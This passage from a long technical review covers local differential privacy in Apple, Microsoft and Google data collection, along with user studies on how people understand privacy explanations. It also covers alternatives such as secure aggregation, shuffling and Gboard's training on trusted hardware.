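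Tang and colleagues praised several safeguards. If someone raised a privacy parameter above 2 in the settings, the software reset it to 1 and in effect kept the record from being sent. Changing the settings required turning off one of the Mac's main security features. These measures protect users against tampering by other people, but Apple can change the settings and the limits in an update. Between two versions of macOS 10.12, it doubled the daily number of new-word records. In a test version of iOS 11, the permitted daily privacy loss was at least 29 higher than before, because Apple had raised the limits for emoji and added data about websites.

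The noise did not protect some information. Records carried labels for the feature and language involved, so Apple could tell, for example, that a device had a Russian keyboard. The software also created a record only for words it had not seen before, so someone with access to the Mac could type an unusual word and check whether a record appeared. If none did, the owner had probably typed that word already.

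### Apple's response and the question of identifiers

Apple had said in 2016 that reports would carry no identifiers. After the study, it published a white paper with more detail. According to Access Now, Apple said in the paper that it did not store IP addresses or other identifying data with the reports and did not try to link reports to users. The paper did not refute the finding that the privacy loss was unlimited over time. Apple had also said it kept data for up to three months, so a single analysis could include many reports from one person.

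Removing identifiers helps. If nobody can tell which reports came from the same phone, a year of reports reveals little more about any one person than a day's. Access Now concluded that even malicious employees would learn almost nothing new about an individual.

Gadotti and colleagues object that this protection requires users to trust Apple, which local privacy was meant to make unnecessary, because the identifiers and IP addresses reach Apple's server before Apple removes them. They add that if users do trust Apple to remove this information, Apple could collect the original emoji without names and still protect privacy in most situations. Removing the identifiers still protects people against an employee who sees the stored reports later. But only the noise protects them against the company itself, or against an intruder who records reports as they arrive, and that protection was weak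 for repeated reports.

### How much repeated reports reveal

Gadotti and colleagues used their pool inference attack, introduced earlier, to estimate how weak Apple's privacy protection was in practice. Apple's 2017 system used $\varepsilon = 4$ for emoji and $\varepsilon = 8$ for websites, with one report a day for each. The device used one of 65,536 hash functions to turn an emoji into a row of 1,024 bits with a single 1, then flipped each bit with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon/2})$. At $\varepsilon = 4$ that probability is 12%, so more than 120 false 1s typically hide the true one.

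In the emoji test, the attacker tries to tell which of six skin tones a person uses most, with each tone available for 228 emoji. For each tone, the attacker calculates how likely the person's reports would be if that tone were the favourite, averaging over how often the person might use it, and guesses the tone with the highest probability. The stronger version also uses each emoji's popularity, which the attacker estimates from a million other people's noisy reports, of the kind Apple would have anyway.

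Gadotti and colleagues tested this on 150,000 simulated users. Random guessing is right 17% of the time. The table shows how often the attack was right:

| Reports from each user | With emoji popularity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (one week) | 29% | 19% |
| 180 (six months) | 64% | 31% |

An attacker can be more accurate by focusing on the users for whom the attack has the highest confidence. After one week, the stronger version of the attack was correct for about 48% of the users in the top 10% by confidence. After 90 days, it was correct for all users in the top 5%.

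When the attacker made a guess for every user, the attack after 90 days was right more than 80% of the time for users who chose skin-toned emoji in 60% of cases and their favourite tone in two-thirds of those. It was right less than 20% of the time for people who rarely used such emoji and had no clear favourite tone. The simulation probably included too many easy targets, because it made every level of use equally common. But the attack was also very effective against people who often used these emoji in a further test with Twitter data.

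The formal $\varepsilon$ after 90 reports is 360, which would permit near certainty about everyone. The attack fell well short of that, so the noise still gave some protection. A better attack might infer more, and skin tone can be a clue to ethnicity. RAPPOR's stored answers would help only partly, because they stop an attacker from averaging only those reports that concern the same emoji. Someone who uses a thumbs-up one day and a wave the next, both in the same skin tone, would still send two separately randomised answers that point to the same group.

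### Microsoft's answer to repeated collection

Microsoft faced a harder version of this problem when it began collecting statistics on how long people use apps in Windows. Time spent in an app changes a little every day, so a stored answer for each exact value would rarely be reused. In 2017 its researchers Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin published a design that rounds the values first.

Suppose an app can be open for up to six hours between reports. The device picks a random threshold, say two and a half hours, and keeps it. It also stores one noisy answer for use above the threshold and one for use below it, and each report sends only the answer that applies. Someone who uses the app for between one and two hours every day sends the same bit every time, so later reports reveal nothing new. Because thresholds vary between devices, the server can still estimate average use.

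The design is weakest when a person's habits change. If someone starts using an app for four hours a day, the bit may change, and the server would then see that something happened and when. The design also flips some of the stored answers at random before sending them, which makes it harder to tell when the change happened. As with RAPPOR, the privacy guarantee comes from local noise alone, but it holds only for people whose habits stay fairly stable.

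### Apple's later designs

In 2022 McMillan and colleagues at Apple proposed a design that relies less on local noise. A phone randomises its answer, then splits it into two coded shares and sends one to each of two servers run by parties that do not cooperate. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the analyst sees only the combined total. Apple and Google had used a similar arrangement for statistics from their Covid-19 exposure notifications.

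The total protects each person much better than their local noise alone, because everyone else's noise also hides them. If each phone uses $\varepsilon = 3$ and more than 1,000 phones take part, the total satisfies $\varepsilon = 1$ with a $\delta$ of one in a million. Each phone specifies a minimum group size, and the servers are supposed to release nothing for a smaller group.

McMillan and colleagues call the local noise a secondary layer, and it is weak in their example settings, with a local $\varepsilon$ of 5 for a typed phrase and 8 for a measure of how well the keyboard predicts text. If the two servers cooperated, or if fake phones made up most of a group, users would have little other protection.

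Besides keeping the privacy budget, the phone checks each question against rules built into the operating system and refuses any that break them. It can also log the questions and answers, which outsiders could inspect. Under these rules, an analyst's mistake makes the results less useful but doesn't reduce users' privacy. The rules don't restrain Apple in the same way, because Apple writes and ships them.

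In April 2025 Apple announced that it would combine differential privacy with synthetic data to improve its AI features. To learn what real emails are like without collecting any, it generates varied artificial messages and sends numerical summaries of them to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device finds the summary closest to a sample of its owner's recent emails. Apple learns which artificial messages devices select most often, but not what any one device selected.

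Apple also uses differential privacy to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. When asked about a phrase, a phone may answer truthfully or at random. Apple said hundreds of people must use the same phrase before it can be discovered. This threshold describes how private the totals are, but to judge whether local noise alone would protect a single answer, a user would need to know how often phones answer at random.

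### What users still have to trust

In all these systems the company writes the randomiser, chooses $\varepsilon$ and decides how often the device reports. It can change any of these in an update, and someone who inspected the previous version has to start again. When a device connects directly to the company's server, the server also sees its IP address and the time, whatever noise the message contains. Specialists can check some of this, and ordinary users very little:

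| Question | Specialist | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| What does the device report? | Yes, easily if the code is public | Only in general terms |
| What is $\varepsilon$ for one report? | Yes | Sometimes, in a technical file |
| What is the total loss over time? | Yes, for the version inspected | No |
| Does the randomiser work correctly? | Yes if the code is public, otherwise with difficulty | No |
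| Does the server discard IP addresses? | No | No |

Specialists can inspect a system much more easily when its code is public. Access Now could read Chrome's settings in the published code, although that code need not match the app the company ships. Tang and colleagues confirmed the bias of the coin flips Apple uses to add noise, but found it difficult to verify the rest of the method from the compiled program. To read the settings on an iPhone, they needed one with its security restrictions removed.

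Apple's 2017 system was unusual in letting iPhone owners open their phone's reports under the privacy settings. The file included the value of epsilon next to the randomised data, but not an explanation of that value or the number of reports the phone had already sent. Most people could do little with this information except decide whether to leave data sharing switched on.

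## User studies: what people understand and agree to share

Most phone owners will never inspect a randomiser, so they depend on what the company tells them. In surveys, many people care about the leaks that local privacy prevents. But after reading that software will add noise to their data, many still think the collector will see the original. Explanations that state who can see what correct some of this misunderstanding, but have had less effect on what people agree to share.

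### Which leaks people care about

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, surveyed two groups of Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants imagined sharing either their salary with a pay-transparency initiative or their medical records with a research non-profit. The first survey asked 1,216 people which leaks they would want to know more about before deciding. The table sets their answers beside what each model typically allows:

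| Who might learn a person's data | People who cared | Possible under central privacy? | Possible under local privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other organisations that receive the dataset | 60% | Yes | No |
| The organisation that collects it | 55% | Yes | No |
| Hackers | 52% | Yes | No |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 44% | Yes | No |
| Readers of published charts | 41% | No | No |
| Police with a court order | 40% | Yes | No |

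Central privacy alone covers only the published charts, which worried fewer than half of the participants. Cummings and her co-authors note that companies can add other safeguards, and that Uber used central privacy to restrict its own analysts. The last column also assumes a small $\varepsilon$.

For each leak that worried a participant, the survey then gave a randomly chosen level of risk: none, low (about the same as the risk of a bank-account breach in the next year), or higher. Among people worried about hackers, a promise of no risk nearly tripled the odds of agreeing to share, compared with the highest risk. Among those worried about the police or about other organisations, it roughly doubled the odds, but a low risk made no significant difference. Differential privacy cannot promise no risk, because it limits what others can learn without ruling it out.

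For the second survey, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work. Most did not indicate whether the system was local or central. The researchers condensed them into six short descriptions and showed 1,208 people either one of the six or none. One description, that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset", multiplied the odds that a reader expected protection from hackers by 2.6 and from the police by 1.9. Those expectations are right for local privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ but wrong for central privacy.

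Five of the six descriptions made people more likely to expect protection from the organisation's data analysts, but none made them more likely to expect protection from the organisation itself. Overall, participants were right about fewer than half of the leaks when the system was local and about half when it was central. None of the descriptions significantly changed their willingness to share.

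### Describing the noise or its consequences

*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a series of experiments with a fictional health app, also run on Mechanical Turk. Participants read 14 questions, half fairly harmless (height, exercise) and half sensitive (drug use, current medication). For each, they said whether the app could use their answer only on the phone, on the company's server as well, or not at all. They did not have to answer the questions.

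The first experiment recruited 598 people and analysed 465, excluding those who rushed or who twice failed to recognise the technique they had read about. The descriptions defined central or local privacy and named organisations that used it. People agreed to server use slightly more often under central privacy, the weaker protection (54.0%), than under local privacy (49.7%). The local figure was also no higher than the 50.2% among people who had read only about the benefits of sharing.

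The researchers then stressed that local differential privacy adds noise before the data leaves the phone. More participants understood the technique, but participants also became more likely to keep sensitive answers on the phone. Xiong and colleagues suspect that participants thought the protection applied only there.

A new description worked better. It said that a break-in at the company could expose people's information under central privacy but not under local privacy. Among 468 participants, agreement to server use was 52.6% for central privacy and 58.7% for local privacy. The central figure was nearly the same as in the first experiment, so the new gap seems to reflect greater willingness to share under local privacy more than alarm about central privacy, though the two experiments used different people.

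Another experiment tested comprehension directly. For local privacy, the table shows how many people correctly answered questions about what three groups could learn:

| Type of description | Attackers | Company's employees | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the technique | 26% | 27% | 32% |
| Consequences of a break-in | 77% | 40% | 51% |
| Path the data takes | 78% | 76% | 76% |

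People who learned that the noise would protect their data from a thief often failed to infer that it would also hide the data from the company's staff. An explanation apparently has to address each group separately. Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them, since only 13% of participants in a separate experiment rated the descriptions they read as hard to follow.

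Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, turned this into a label, like those on food packets, that lists who will and won't be able to see the data. They surveyed 698 Americans through the survey platform Prolific about giving medical records to a non-profit. Each participant read one of eight explanations of one model. The explanations used various combinations of the label, a short account of the noise and a comparison with a disguise, or used the 2020 text about break-ins. Participants who saw the label answered about one more of the five questions correctly than those who read the 2020 text. Explanations without the label didn't significantly improve scores.

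People were more willing to share under the local model than under the central one (odds ratio 1.46, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2). If half would share under the central model, about 59% would share under the local one. People also trusted the non-profit more. The label clearly improved comprehension, but the choice of explanation had no significant effect on sharing. The survey had fewer than 90 people for each explanation, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The label alone roughly halved the odds of sharing, but this result was just short of statistical significance.

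Participants who read about the local model answered about 1.2 fewer questions correctly than those who read about the central one. Smart and colleagues think people start out expecting something closer to central privacy. The quiz may exaggerate the gap, because all five leaks it asked about were impossible under local privacy, while four were possible under central privacy. A participant who assumed that everybody could see everything would therefore score zero on the local version and four on the central one. Some of the apparent confusion may be distrust, since 88 participants said they distrusted the non-profit or the protection.

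### Seeing one model or several

In *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2022) used diagrams to show how an app could protect location data with central noise, local noise, or local noise plus an intermediary that shuffles the reports.

In the first experiment, 300 people saw all three versions. The researchers took ratings only from the 261 who had answered enough comprehension questions correctly. On a seven-point scale, they rated the privacy of the local version at 5.66 and the central one at 4.56. Their willingness to share was 5.06 for local and 4.44 for central. In the second experiment, each person saw only one version, and the difference in perceived privacy disappeared, with ratings of 5.77 for local and 5.92 for central.

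The second experiment is more realistic, because phone users are usually offered one system with nothing to compare it to. The preference may have disappeared because only 29% of those who saw the central diagram realised that the company received their data without noise, so most had no reason to rate the central model lower. The 2020 and 2024 studies did find that people who saw only one model were more willing to share data under local privacy, but their wording pointed more directly to the dangers of the central model.

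The data from this second experiment warrant some caution. Of the 295 participants, 73 chose the first answer to every comprehension question, and Xiong and colleagues excluded them before comparing the ratings. About 61% of the participants had experience in computing, so ordinary phone owners might understand the diagrams less well.

### Putting ε into words

Most of these explanations leave out how strong the protection is. The 2024 label says the non-profit's employees "will not be able to see your information". That is a reasonable summary for the small $\varepsilon$ that Smart and colleagues assumed, but it would be false for a yes-or-no answer at $\varepsilon = 8$.

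In an earlier experiment, which both papers by Xiong's teams describe, Bullek and colleagues made the noise visible with a coloured spinner that sometimes replaced a participant's answer. After using it, participants chose one of three noise levels for a very sensitive question. Three-quarters chose the most noise, but 20% chose the least. Some of them explained that they wanted to answer truthfully, and seemed to see the noise as lying.

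In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) asked 963 people about a workplace scenario under central privacy. The best explanations gave odds by telling a participant how many of 100 possible published reports would lead someone to believe she had given a particular answer, first if she did not take part and then if she did. People judged the risk better from these odds than from examples of noisy reports. They were also more willing to share when they had some information about $\varepsilon$, and less willing as the protection weakened. However, the odds did not make them feel they understood the protection better.

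The same format would work for a phone that reports a yes-or-no fact by randomised response. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a company could tell users that 73 of 100 people whose true answer is yes would report yes, as would 27 of 100 whose true answer is no. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the numbers would round to 100 and 0, and few people would think their answers were private.

*Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) measures how comfortable people say they would be sharing their writing after software had rewritten it with different amounts of noise.

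The privacy protection for a model update at $\varepsilon = 500$ would be much harder to explain. Bhowmick and colleagues' defence of such values depends on what the attacker already knows, so anyone explaining the protection honestly would have to say that the noise may stop a stranger from reconstructing a photograph but may not stop an acquaintance from confirming a guess. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not test explanations of this kind.

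### Testing for privacy theatre

"Privacy theatre" means measures that make people feel better protected while doing little or nothing to protect them. A company could do this by advertising differential privacy but choosing a very large $\varepsilon$. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) tested whether this would persuade people to share more data.

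The researchers asked Americans to share a year of browsing history, reduced to whether they had visited each of 200 websites. In the main experiment, with 308 people, the software would supposedly flip 49%, 25% or 1% of the answers before sending them. The researchers put the total $\varepsilon$ at 9, 220 and 920, respectively. At the weakest setting, only about two of the 200 answers would change, so the researchers would receive an almost exact record.

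Participants read one of three explanations. Uber's left out $\varepsilon$, one adapted from Apple's gave $\varepsilon$ as a bare number, and the researchers' own said how many answers would change. Anyone who agreed to share saw a progress bar that appeared to upload the data. The researchers collected nothing and revealed this afterwards, but participants believed the data collection was real when they chose whether to share.

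Neither the amount of noise nor the explanation significantly affected sharing, and 76% of people did not change their answer after reading about the protection. A larger repeat of the experiment found no effect either. There was therefore no evidence that a vague label tricks people into sharing. But a company that disclosed it used almost no noise might lose few contributors, and so have little commercial reason to add more.

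This seems to conflict with the workplace survey, where people shared less as the protection weakened. One explanation is that people in the workplace survey were responding to a hypothetical scenario and had been asked to concentrate on the odds. The browsing request came from academics, and 64% of participants were willing before they heard of any protection. Some trusted the researchers, some felt they had nothing to hide, and some in an earlier round feared losing their payment if they refused. People might have responded differently to an advertising company.

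People did hold the false beliefs that theatre relies on. In both rounds, 59% understood that a thief who stole the modified data could not be certain which sites they had visited. Only 29% in the first round and 39% in the second understood that the same was true of the researchers, so people underestimated the protection. In the second survey by Cummings and colleagues, the descriptions led people to make the more dangerous error of expecting protection from hackers that central privacy does not provide.

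*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) also asked people to decide about data they had just produced. After questioning a chatbot about upcoming ballots, 205 Swiss residents chose whether to donate their anonymised conversations for training an open-source model. The experiment did not involve differential privacy. It varied whether people saw a label describing the data and its safeguards, and whether they could limit how the project used their conversations. Neither made a significant difference, because 91.7% donated, which left little room for an increase. But people who could set limits did so, which suggests that people can agree to share data despite having reservations about how it will be used.

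These two experiments come closer to real behaviour than the surveys about hypothetical choices, but neither measured how many phone owners opt in to a company's own data collection. Even a real opt-in rate would be hard to interpret, because it would depend partly on how the company words the request, whether the setting is on by default, and how much people trust the brand.

### Trust that noise can't supply

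People also refuse to share data for reasons that improving the noise would not address. In one of their 2020 experiments, Xiong and colleagues asked 142 people why they had declined to share sensitive health information. A third distrusted the technique, but 37% thought the information was too private to share, and 19% distrusted the app or technology companies in general.

People may still object to training when their data stays on the device. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that patients could lose trust in a hospital if they were surprised to learn that it had trained a model on their records, even if no records left the building. This is an ethical argument, not a survey result, but it is plausible because adding noise does not address objections to the purpose of the training.

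People are similarly suspicious of hardware protection. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) studied how people without technical expertise responded to explanations of trusted execution environments, which shield data from a server's operator. Of the 660 comments from 382 participants, 392 mentioned something that made the data feel unsafe and 249 mentioned something that made it feel safe.

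### Experts as stand-ins for users

Xiong and colleagues doubt that ordinary users could choose $\varepsilon$. They expect people to rely on experts, as people do with privacy policies. Few people read these policies, but specialists and lawyers sometimes use them to expose a company. Local privacy suits this arrangement because the randomiser runs where outsiders can examine it, as they did with Apple's.

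This makes a company more accountable, but to give users transparency, someone has to do the inspection, repeat it after updates, and publish the result in a form that people can use. Smart and colleagues mention a proposal by one of differential privacy's inventors for a public register of the $\varepsilon$ values that firms use. *We Need a Standard* (2025) describes work on a standard label, for which the researchers sought specialists with at least five years' experience in the field. A label could list who can see the data and give the odds at the system's actual $\varepsilon$, calculated over all the reports a phone sends.

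The label would also need independent checks. Smart and colleagues (2024) point out that Apple's existing privacy labels for apps can be inaccurate, partly because developers struggle to fill them in correctly. Without such checks, a clear label could do more harm than a confusing one, because people would understand and believe its claims.

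## Engineering reports: other ways to avoid trusting the server

Engineers have built alternatives to local noise that also keep a server from reading what each phone sends. These need much less noise, but users must trust someone besides whoever wrote the phone's software. The table compares them on the earlier count of a million phones. In every row, the published total satisfies $\varepsilon = 1$, with a small $\delta$ for shuffling.

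| Method | Who else has to behave well | What a failure exposes | Standard error of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise | Nobody | Nothing more | 960 |
| Trust graph with 10,000 trusted people | The person each user chose | Clean answers from that person's group | 141 |
| Shuffling | The intermediary that mixes the reports, and most phones | Each phone's report at $\varepsilon = 8$ | 18 |
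| Secure aggregation with shared noise | Enough of the other phones | Nearly clean answers | 1.4 |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, the data centre and outside auditors | Clean answers from everyone | 1.4 |

### Adding up masked messages

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of many updates without seeing any individual update. Most later work builds on a protocol that Google researchers published in 2017.

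Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 105 becomes 5. Each pair agrees on a random mask: 30 for Ann and Ben, 62 for Ann and Cleo, and 81 for Ben and Cleo. In each pair, one person adds the mask to their number and the other subtracts it from theirs.

| Client | Number | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | +30, +62 | 97 |
| Ben | 7 | −30, +81 | 58 |
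| Cleo | 9 | −62, −81 | 66 |

The messages add up to 221, which wraps around to 21, the true sum. Each message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the client holds, so the server learns nothing from any one message on its own.

The pairs can agree on masks even though all their messages pass through the server. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the standard building blocks. Each client keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Ann combines her secret key with Ben's public key and gets the same number that Ben gets from his secret key and her public key. The server can't compute this number from the public keys alone. The pair then uses it to seed a random-number generator, which produces a mask for every entry in the update.

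Phones often drop out, and then the masks no longer cancel. If Cleo's battery dies before she sends her message, the server gets 155 from the other two, which wraps around to 55 instead of 12. To prepare for this, clients split their secret keys into pieces and give the pieces to one another. If Ann and Ben hand over their pieces of Cleo's key, the server can work out her two masks, subtract them and get 12.

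But Cleo's message may only have been late. When it arrives, the server already has her masks and can recover her 9. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits the secret that generates it among the other clients too. The others help the server remove the private mask of a client who stayed, or the paired masks of one who left, but never both. A malicious server might tell Ann that Cleo left and Ben that she stayed, so in a stricter version the clients confirm that they all received the same list of who stayed.

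The protocol hides Ann's number only if other clients are real. A server that invented Ben and Cleo could subtract their numbers from the total to get Ann's. The masks also don't hide what the sum reveals, and a malicious server could alter the model so that one person's record stood out in the sum.

Liao and colleagues add a check for a server that returns a false total. The clients compute a list of random numbers from the server's result. Each client multiplies its own update by the list, entry by entry, and shares only the sum of the products, under a mask. For example, if the updates are (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 2) and the random numbers are (3, 5), the clients' sums add up to 13 + 9 + 16 = 38, and the correct total, (6, 4), also gives 38. With the same random numbers, a false total of (6, 5) would give 43. The server can't choose a false total to fit the random numbers, because changing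 the total changes them. The check assumes that no client helps the server cheat.

In 2018, Bhowmick and colleagues doubted that phones and watches could handle the extra communication that secure aggregation requires. They were too pessimistic about phones, since Google has run two generations of secure aggregation at scale. But Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, concede that its use stayed limited because phones had to stay online for several rounds of messages.

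### Sharing out the noise

An exact sum can still reveal information about individuals, so somebody has to add noise to it. If the server adds the noise, users must trust it to add enough. With *distributed noise*, each client adds a small share before masking its message, and the shares add up to the noise a trusted server would have added.

For the count of a million phones at $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise must give the total a standard error of about 1.4. Laplace noise has a whole-number version that can be split into any number of independent shares. With one share per phone, almost every share is zero, and on average only about one phone in the million changes its answer. The total is as accurate as with a trusted server, but anyone who removed the masks would see nearly everyone's true answer.

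Clients who know their own shares of the noise can also subtract them from the total. If half the phones collude with the server, or don't add their noise, the variance that protects the rest is halved. Designers can compensate by doubling the variance of each share, which raises the standard error of the count from 1.4 to only about 2.

Some designs replace the masks with several servers. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) describes one in which each client adds Laplace noise to its update and splits the result into random pieces, one for each intermediate server. With two servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 100, a client could split 7 into 52 and 55. Neither piece reveals anything on its own, and each server passes on only the sum of the pieces it receives. If all the servers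 pool their pieces, they can reassemble each client's noisy update. If any server goes offline, nobody can recover the total.

Wei and colleagues report much better accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting a message doesn't change the total, so the improvement has to come from adding less noise to each update. Clients therefore have less protection if the servers cooperate.

### Mixing up the reports

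Shuffling, which Bittau and colleagues proposed to remedy RAPPOR's problems, is simpler. An intermediary removes the senders' details from the randomised reports and shuffles the reports before the server sees them.

In the earlier example of a city block, the police could find the right 19 phones at $\varepsilon = 8$ by looking for those that had reported yes twice. Without names on the reports, they can't tell which ones came from the same phone, so a true yes stays hidden among hundreds of false ones.

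Feldman, McMillan and Talwar quantified this effect in *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020). If $n$ users each send one report with a local guarantee of $\varepsilon_0$, the shuffled collection satisfies central differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon \le \log\left(1 + \frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_0}+1}\left(\frac{8\sqrt{e^{\varepsilon_0}\log(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{8e^{\varepsilon_0}}{n}\right)\right),$$

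provided that $\varepsilon_0$ is at most $\log(n/(16\log(2/\delta)))$. With a million phones, $\varepsilon_0 = 8$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, $\varepsilon$ comes to 1.0. The count then has a standard error of 18, as it would with local noise at $\varepsilon = 8$, but anyone who sees only the shuffled reports faces a limit of 1.

If the intermediary passes the names to the server, users are left with $\varepsilon = 8$, which protects a yes-or-no answer very little. Fake phones also weaken the guarantee, because the server can identify and discard the reports it created. If 900,000 of the million phones were fake, the theorem would no longer apply at $\varepsilon_0 = 8$.

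Shuffling helps much less with whole model updates. Even with ten million phones, the theorem covers only $\varepsilon_0$ up to about 10.7, but the 2018 networks needed values in the hundreds or thousands. The experiments reflect this difficulty. The five papers on federated learning with shuffling that Wei and colleagues list all used logistic regressions or shallow networks, with at most 60,000 clients.

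### Trusting some people and not others

Central differential privacy assumes that everyone trusts the server, while local differential privacy assumes that nobody trusts anyone else. Most people trust some parties and not others. They might share their location with a partner or their medical records with a clinic, but not share either with a technology company.

In *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (2025), Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues at Google represent trust relationships as a network that links any two users who trust each other. For each user, whatever she and the people she trusts send to others must satisfy differential privacy with respect to her data, even if everyone outside that group pools their information.

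To compute a total, the designers choose a set of people such that everyone is either in the set or trusts someone in it. Each user sends her true answer to one of these people, who sums the answers, adds Laplace noise once, and publishes the result. If $T$ people do this, the standard error of the grand total is $\sqrt{2T}/\varepsilon$.

Suppose a million patients each trust one of 10,000 clinics. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the standard error is 141, about a seventh of what purely local noise gives. If each patient instead trusts only one member of their four-person household, the server adds up 250,000 noisy subtotals and the error is 707, which is too small an improvement over local noise to justify the effort. Ghazi and colleagues proved that some such loss is unavoidable, because the error has to grow with the number of users who have no trusted contact in common.

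The method suits organisations that already hold people's records, such as the hospitals discussed earlier. It is less practical for phones, because a user would have to find someone willing to receive her data, and that person could leak it or lose the phone storing it.

### Gboard's path to trusted hardware

Google has tried several of these approaches on Gboard. It demonstrated federated learning for the keyboard in 2017 and added formal differential privacy in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes federated learning as keeping raw training data on each user's device. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported also using secure aggregation and discussed trusted hardware as a future direction.

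The first part of Gboard to change was the search for new words for the keyboard to recognise, which had used LDP-TrieHH, an algorithm based on local differential privacy. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) described using secure hardware on the server for this kind of work. A year later, InfoQ (2025) reported that Google had replaced LDP-TrieHH with a hardware-based system that covers more than 900 languages. Google thus moved away from local noise even though it had the users and expertise to make it work. It published the server's source code, according to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google then used the same technology to study how people use generative AI on their devices.

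In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Google had moved the training of Gboard's language models to trusted hardware too. Phones previously computed gradients and uploaded them. They now upload encrypted training data, and the server computes the gradients.

### How a phone controls data it has given away

The new system runs on servers with trusted execution environments from AMD and Intel. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory so the machine's operator can't read it. It also signs an *attestation*, which identifies exactly which software is running. If anyone alters the software, the attestation changes.

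Before a phone uploads anything, it gets an encryption key from a key service that runs on a group of protected machines. The key comes with an access policy, a file that contains the full text of the Python program allowed to use the data and digital fingerprints of the software that will run the program. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy appear in a public log. It then encrypts its data, ties the data to that policy, and uploads it.

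The encrypted data stays in storage until training begins. The key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches the policy. That machine may pass some of the work to other machines after checking their attestations. The program trains the model, adds the noise for central differential privacy, and releases the result. One of the published policies limits the total privacy loss, and the program stops with an error if training would exceed that limit.

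The key service also guards against repeated runs. Suppose the program releases a noisy model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from the state it saved after round 200 or later, but not from round 199. Restarting from round 199 would release a second version of the round-200 model with fresh noise, and an operator who forced enough crashes could average out the noise. Keys expire, for example after 30 days, although the service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

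Outsiders can read every program in the log and rebuild the software from its source code to check the fingerprints. But the phone checks only that a program is in the log, so if Google published one that released everyone's typing, phones would accept it and users would depend on an auditor to notice. Google can also keep some settings and some of the steps that process individual users' data unpublished. Daly and colleagues argue that auditors can still confirm the privacy guarantee by checking how the public program handles these parts.

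### What the new system gained

The old system could use a phone only if it was available at the right moment. In one Japanese-language training run, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

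Having all the data in advance also reduces the noise needed, because the program can plan when to use each upload. An English-language model was trained for 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 contributions per round, or 32.5 million in all. With 11.8 million uploads, no phone had to contribute more than three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the old system, a phone could contribute up to eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart, and the same guarantee would have required 85% more noise.

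Daly and colleagues state the guarantee in *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, or zCDP. Instead of capping the largest change in the odds, zCDP limits a kind of average over all outputs. A procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameter $\rho$ if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every $\alpha > 1$,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_{o \sim M(D')}\left[\left(\frac{\Pr[M(D)=o]}{\Pr[M(D')=o]}\right)^{\alpha}\right] \le \rho\,\alpha.$$

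Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, added to a quantity that one person can change by at most $\Delta$, gives $\rho = \Delta^2/2\sigma^2$.

The best new model had a privacy budget of $\rho = 0.215$, about a third of the 0.641 for the English model then in use. The improvement looks smaller in the more familiar $\varepsilon$, which falls from about 8.3 to 4.7 by the standard conversion with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the training data included a particular phone could be right at most 63% of the time, compared with 71% before. Randomised response would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.5 to give the same limit, and nobody has trained a useful language model at that level. The 63% limit applies only to people who see the released models, and it assumes that the hardware keeps data confidential.

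Google tested the new model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment, and found no meaningful change in how fast people typed or how often they corrected Gboard's suggestions. The gain in efficiency instead improved privacy and cut training time from two months to three weeks.

The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, slightly fewer than the Reddit model in the 2018 experiments. Much larger models would probably require protected graphics processors, which the system does not yet use.

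### Watching the memory from outside

The operator of a protected machine can't read its memory but can often see which parts of memory a program accesses, and when. Such patterns are called *side channels*, and Intel, AMD and Arm leave programmers to deal with several of them.

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by Google researchers, shows a leak in the program that counts new words for Gboard. The program keeps a list with one entry for each distinct word. The test used web addresses instead of words. Nine users reported "normal.com", and a tenth reported either the same address or "embarrassing.com". A new address needs a new entry, so the program took a longer path through memory for "embarrassing.com", and the operator could tell which address the tenth user had reported.

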